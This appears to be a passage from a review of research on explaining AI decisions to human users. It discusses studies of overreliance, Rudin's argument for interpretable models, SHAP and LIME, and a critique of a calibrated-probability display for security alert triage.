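A different response is to judge an explanation by how quickly someone can check it. An analyst can check "The shipping address is 900 kilometres from the billing address" with one look at the order. A contribution of 0.07 from an obscure statistic may take several minutes to check or be impossible to verify. In interviews after the follow-up experiment, the fraud analysts asked for reasons they could easily compare with the rest of the data or their team's usual practice. They also wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been.

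In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people recruited online to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research, with the source documents one click away. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less often when they also had a written explanation, which suggests that people may check less when they are given a fluent explanation. Because every participant could open the documents, the experiment can't show how much that access reduced overreliance.

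Showing more of a system's workings doesn't necessarily make its mistakes easier to find. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two assessments. When the assessments agreed, people who could see this followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. When the assessments disagreed, seeing the disagreement didn't change people's decisions.

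The researchers had arranged for the advice to be right 75 per cent of the time in both cases, so agreement did not make it more likely to be right. The participants' reaction was reasonable, because in ordinary life agreement between independent sources is good evidence. The same reaction is a mistake when the sources aren't independent, as can happen with matching reports in the coastguard's evidence matrix.

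### Whether to explain the model or replace it

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should not depend on black-box models with separate explanations. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If the explanation matches only 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which. She recommends models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or point scores. She also disputes that these are generally less accurate, at least on tabular data with meaningful features. Her best-known example is a short rule list using age, sex and criminal record that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts.

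The usual argument for complex models is that they are more accurate, and that accuracy saves more money or lives than readability. Jesus and colleagues agree, writing that simpler models generally predict much less well than tree ensembles or deep neural networks. They did not test this on the merchant's data because they did not have permission to change the model. Amarasinghe and colleagues list readable models among the options still to be tried. The sepsis results slightly favour Rudin's case for readable models, since a Bayesian network matched an ordinary machine-learning model almost exactly, but they cover only one task.

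Her point about faithfulness applies more strongly to some methods than to others. LIME substitutes a simpler model that can be wrong about the original. SHAP's shares, when calculated exactly, always add up to the model's output, so they aren't wrong in that sense. But each share is an average over all orderings of the features, while the analyst wants to know how the score would change if the new device turned out to be legitimate. With a ten-line rule list, the analyst could work that out directly.

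But a readable model also has to be small. Even the four-variable smuggling network needs an explanation, though that explanation is built from parts an expert can dispute. The fraud experiments don't show whether a rule list would have helped the analysts more, because they compared only different explanations of the same forest.

### Security alerts and simulated analysts

Teams that guard computer networks face a similar choice between closing an alert and escalating it. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose showing them a calibrated probability (one that matches how often such alerts are real), an uncertainty label and a recommendation based on costs. They count a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 0.09. They tested the idea on a public set of network records with two classifiers:

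| Classifier and display | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, label only | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression, raw confidence | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression, proposed display | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, label only | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest, raw confidence | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
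| Random forest, proposed display | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

A fixed rule, not an analyst, made these decisions. It escalated at a probability of 0.5 for the label, 0.7 for raw confidence and 0.09 for the proposed display. The results therefore show that a threshold suited to the costs lowers them, which follows from the arithmetic. They can't show that raw confidence makes people too strict, because Chowdhury and Tanvir built that assumption into the rule. Even with that assumption, raw confidence had slightly lower costs than the label for the random forest.

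The design also changes the calibration and the threshold together, so the improvement may come almost entirely from the lower threshold. The uncertainty label contributed nothing. A safety rule escalates alerts labeled "high uncertainty", meaning those with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, but the system already escalates everything above 0.09.

The paper proposes a study with 40 participants that has not yet taken place. The simulated analyst escalates every alert above the threshold, but alerts just above it are false about ten times out of eleven, so a real analyst would be prone to take alerts less seriously (the cry-wolf effect).
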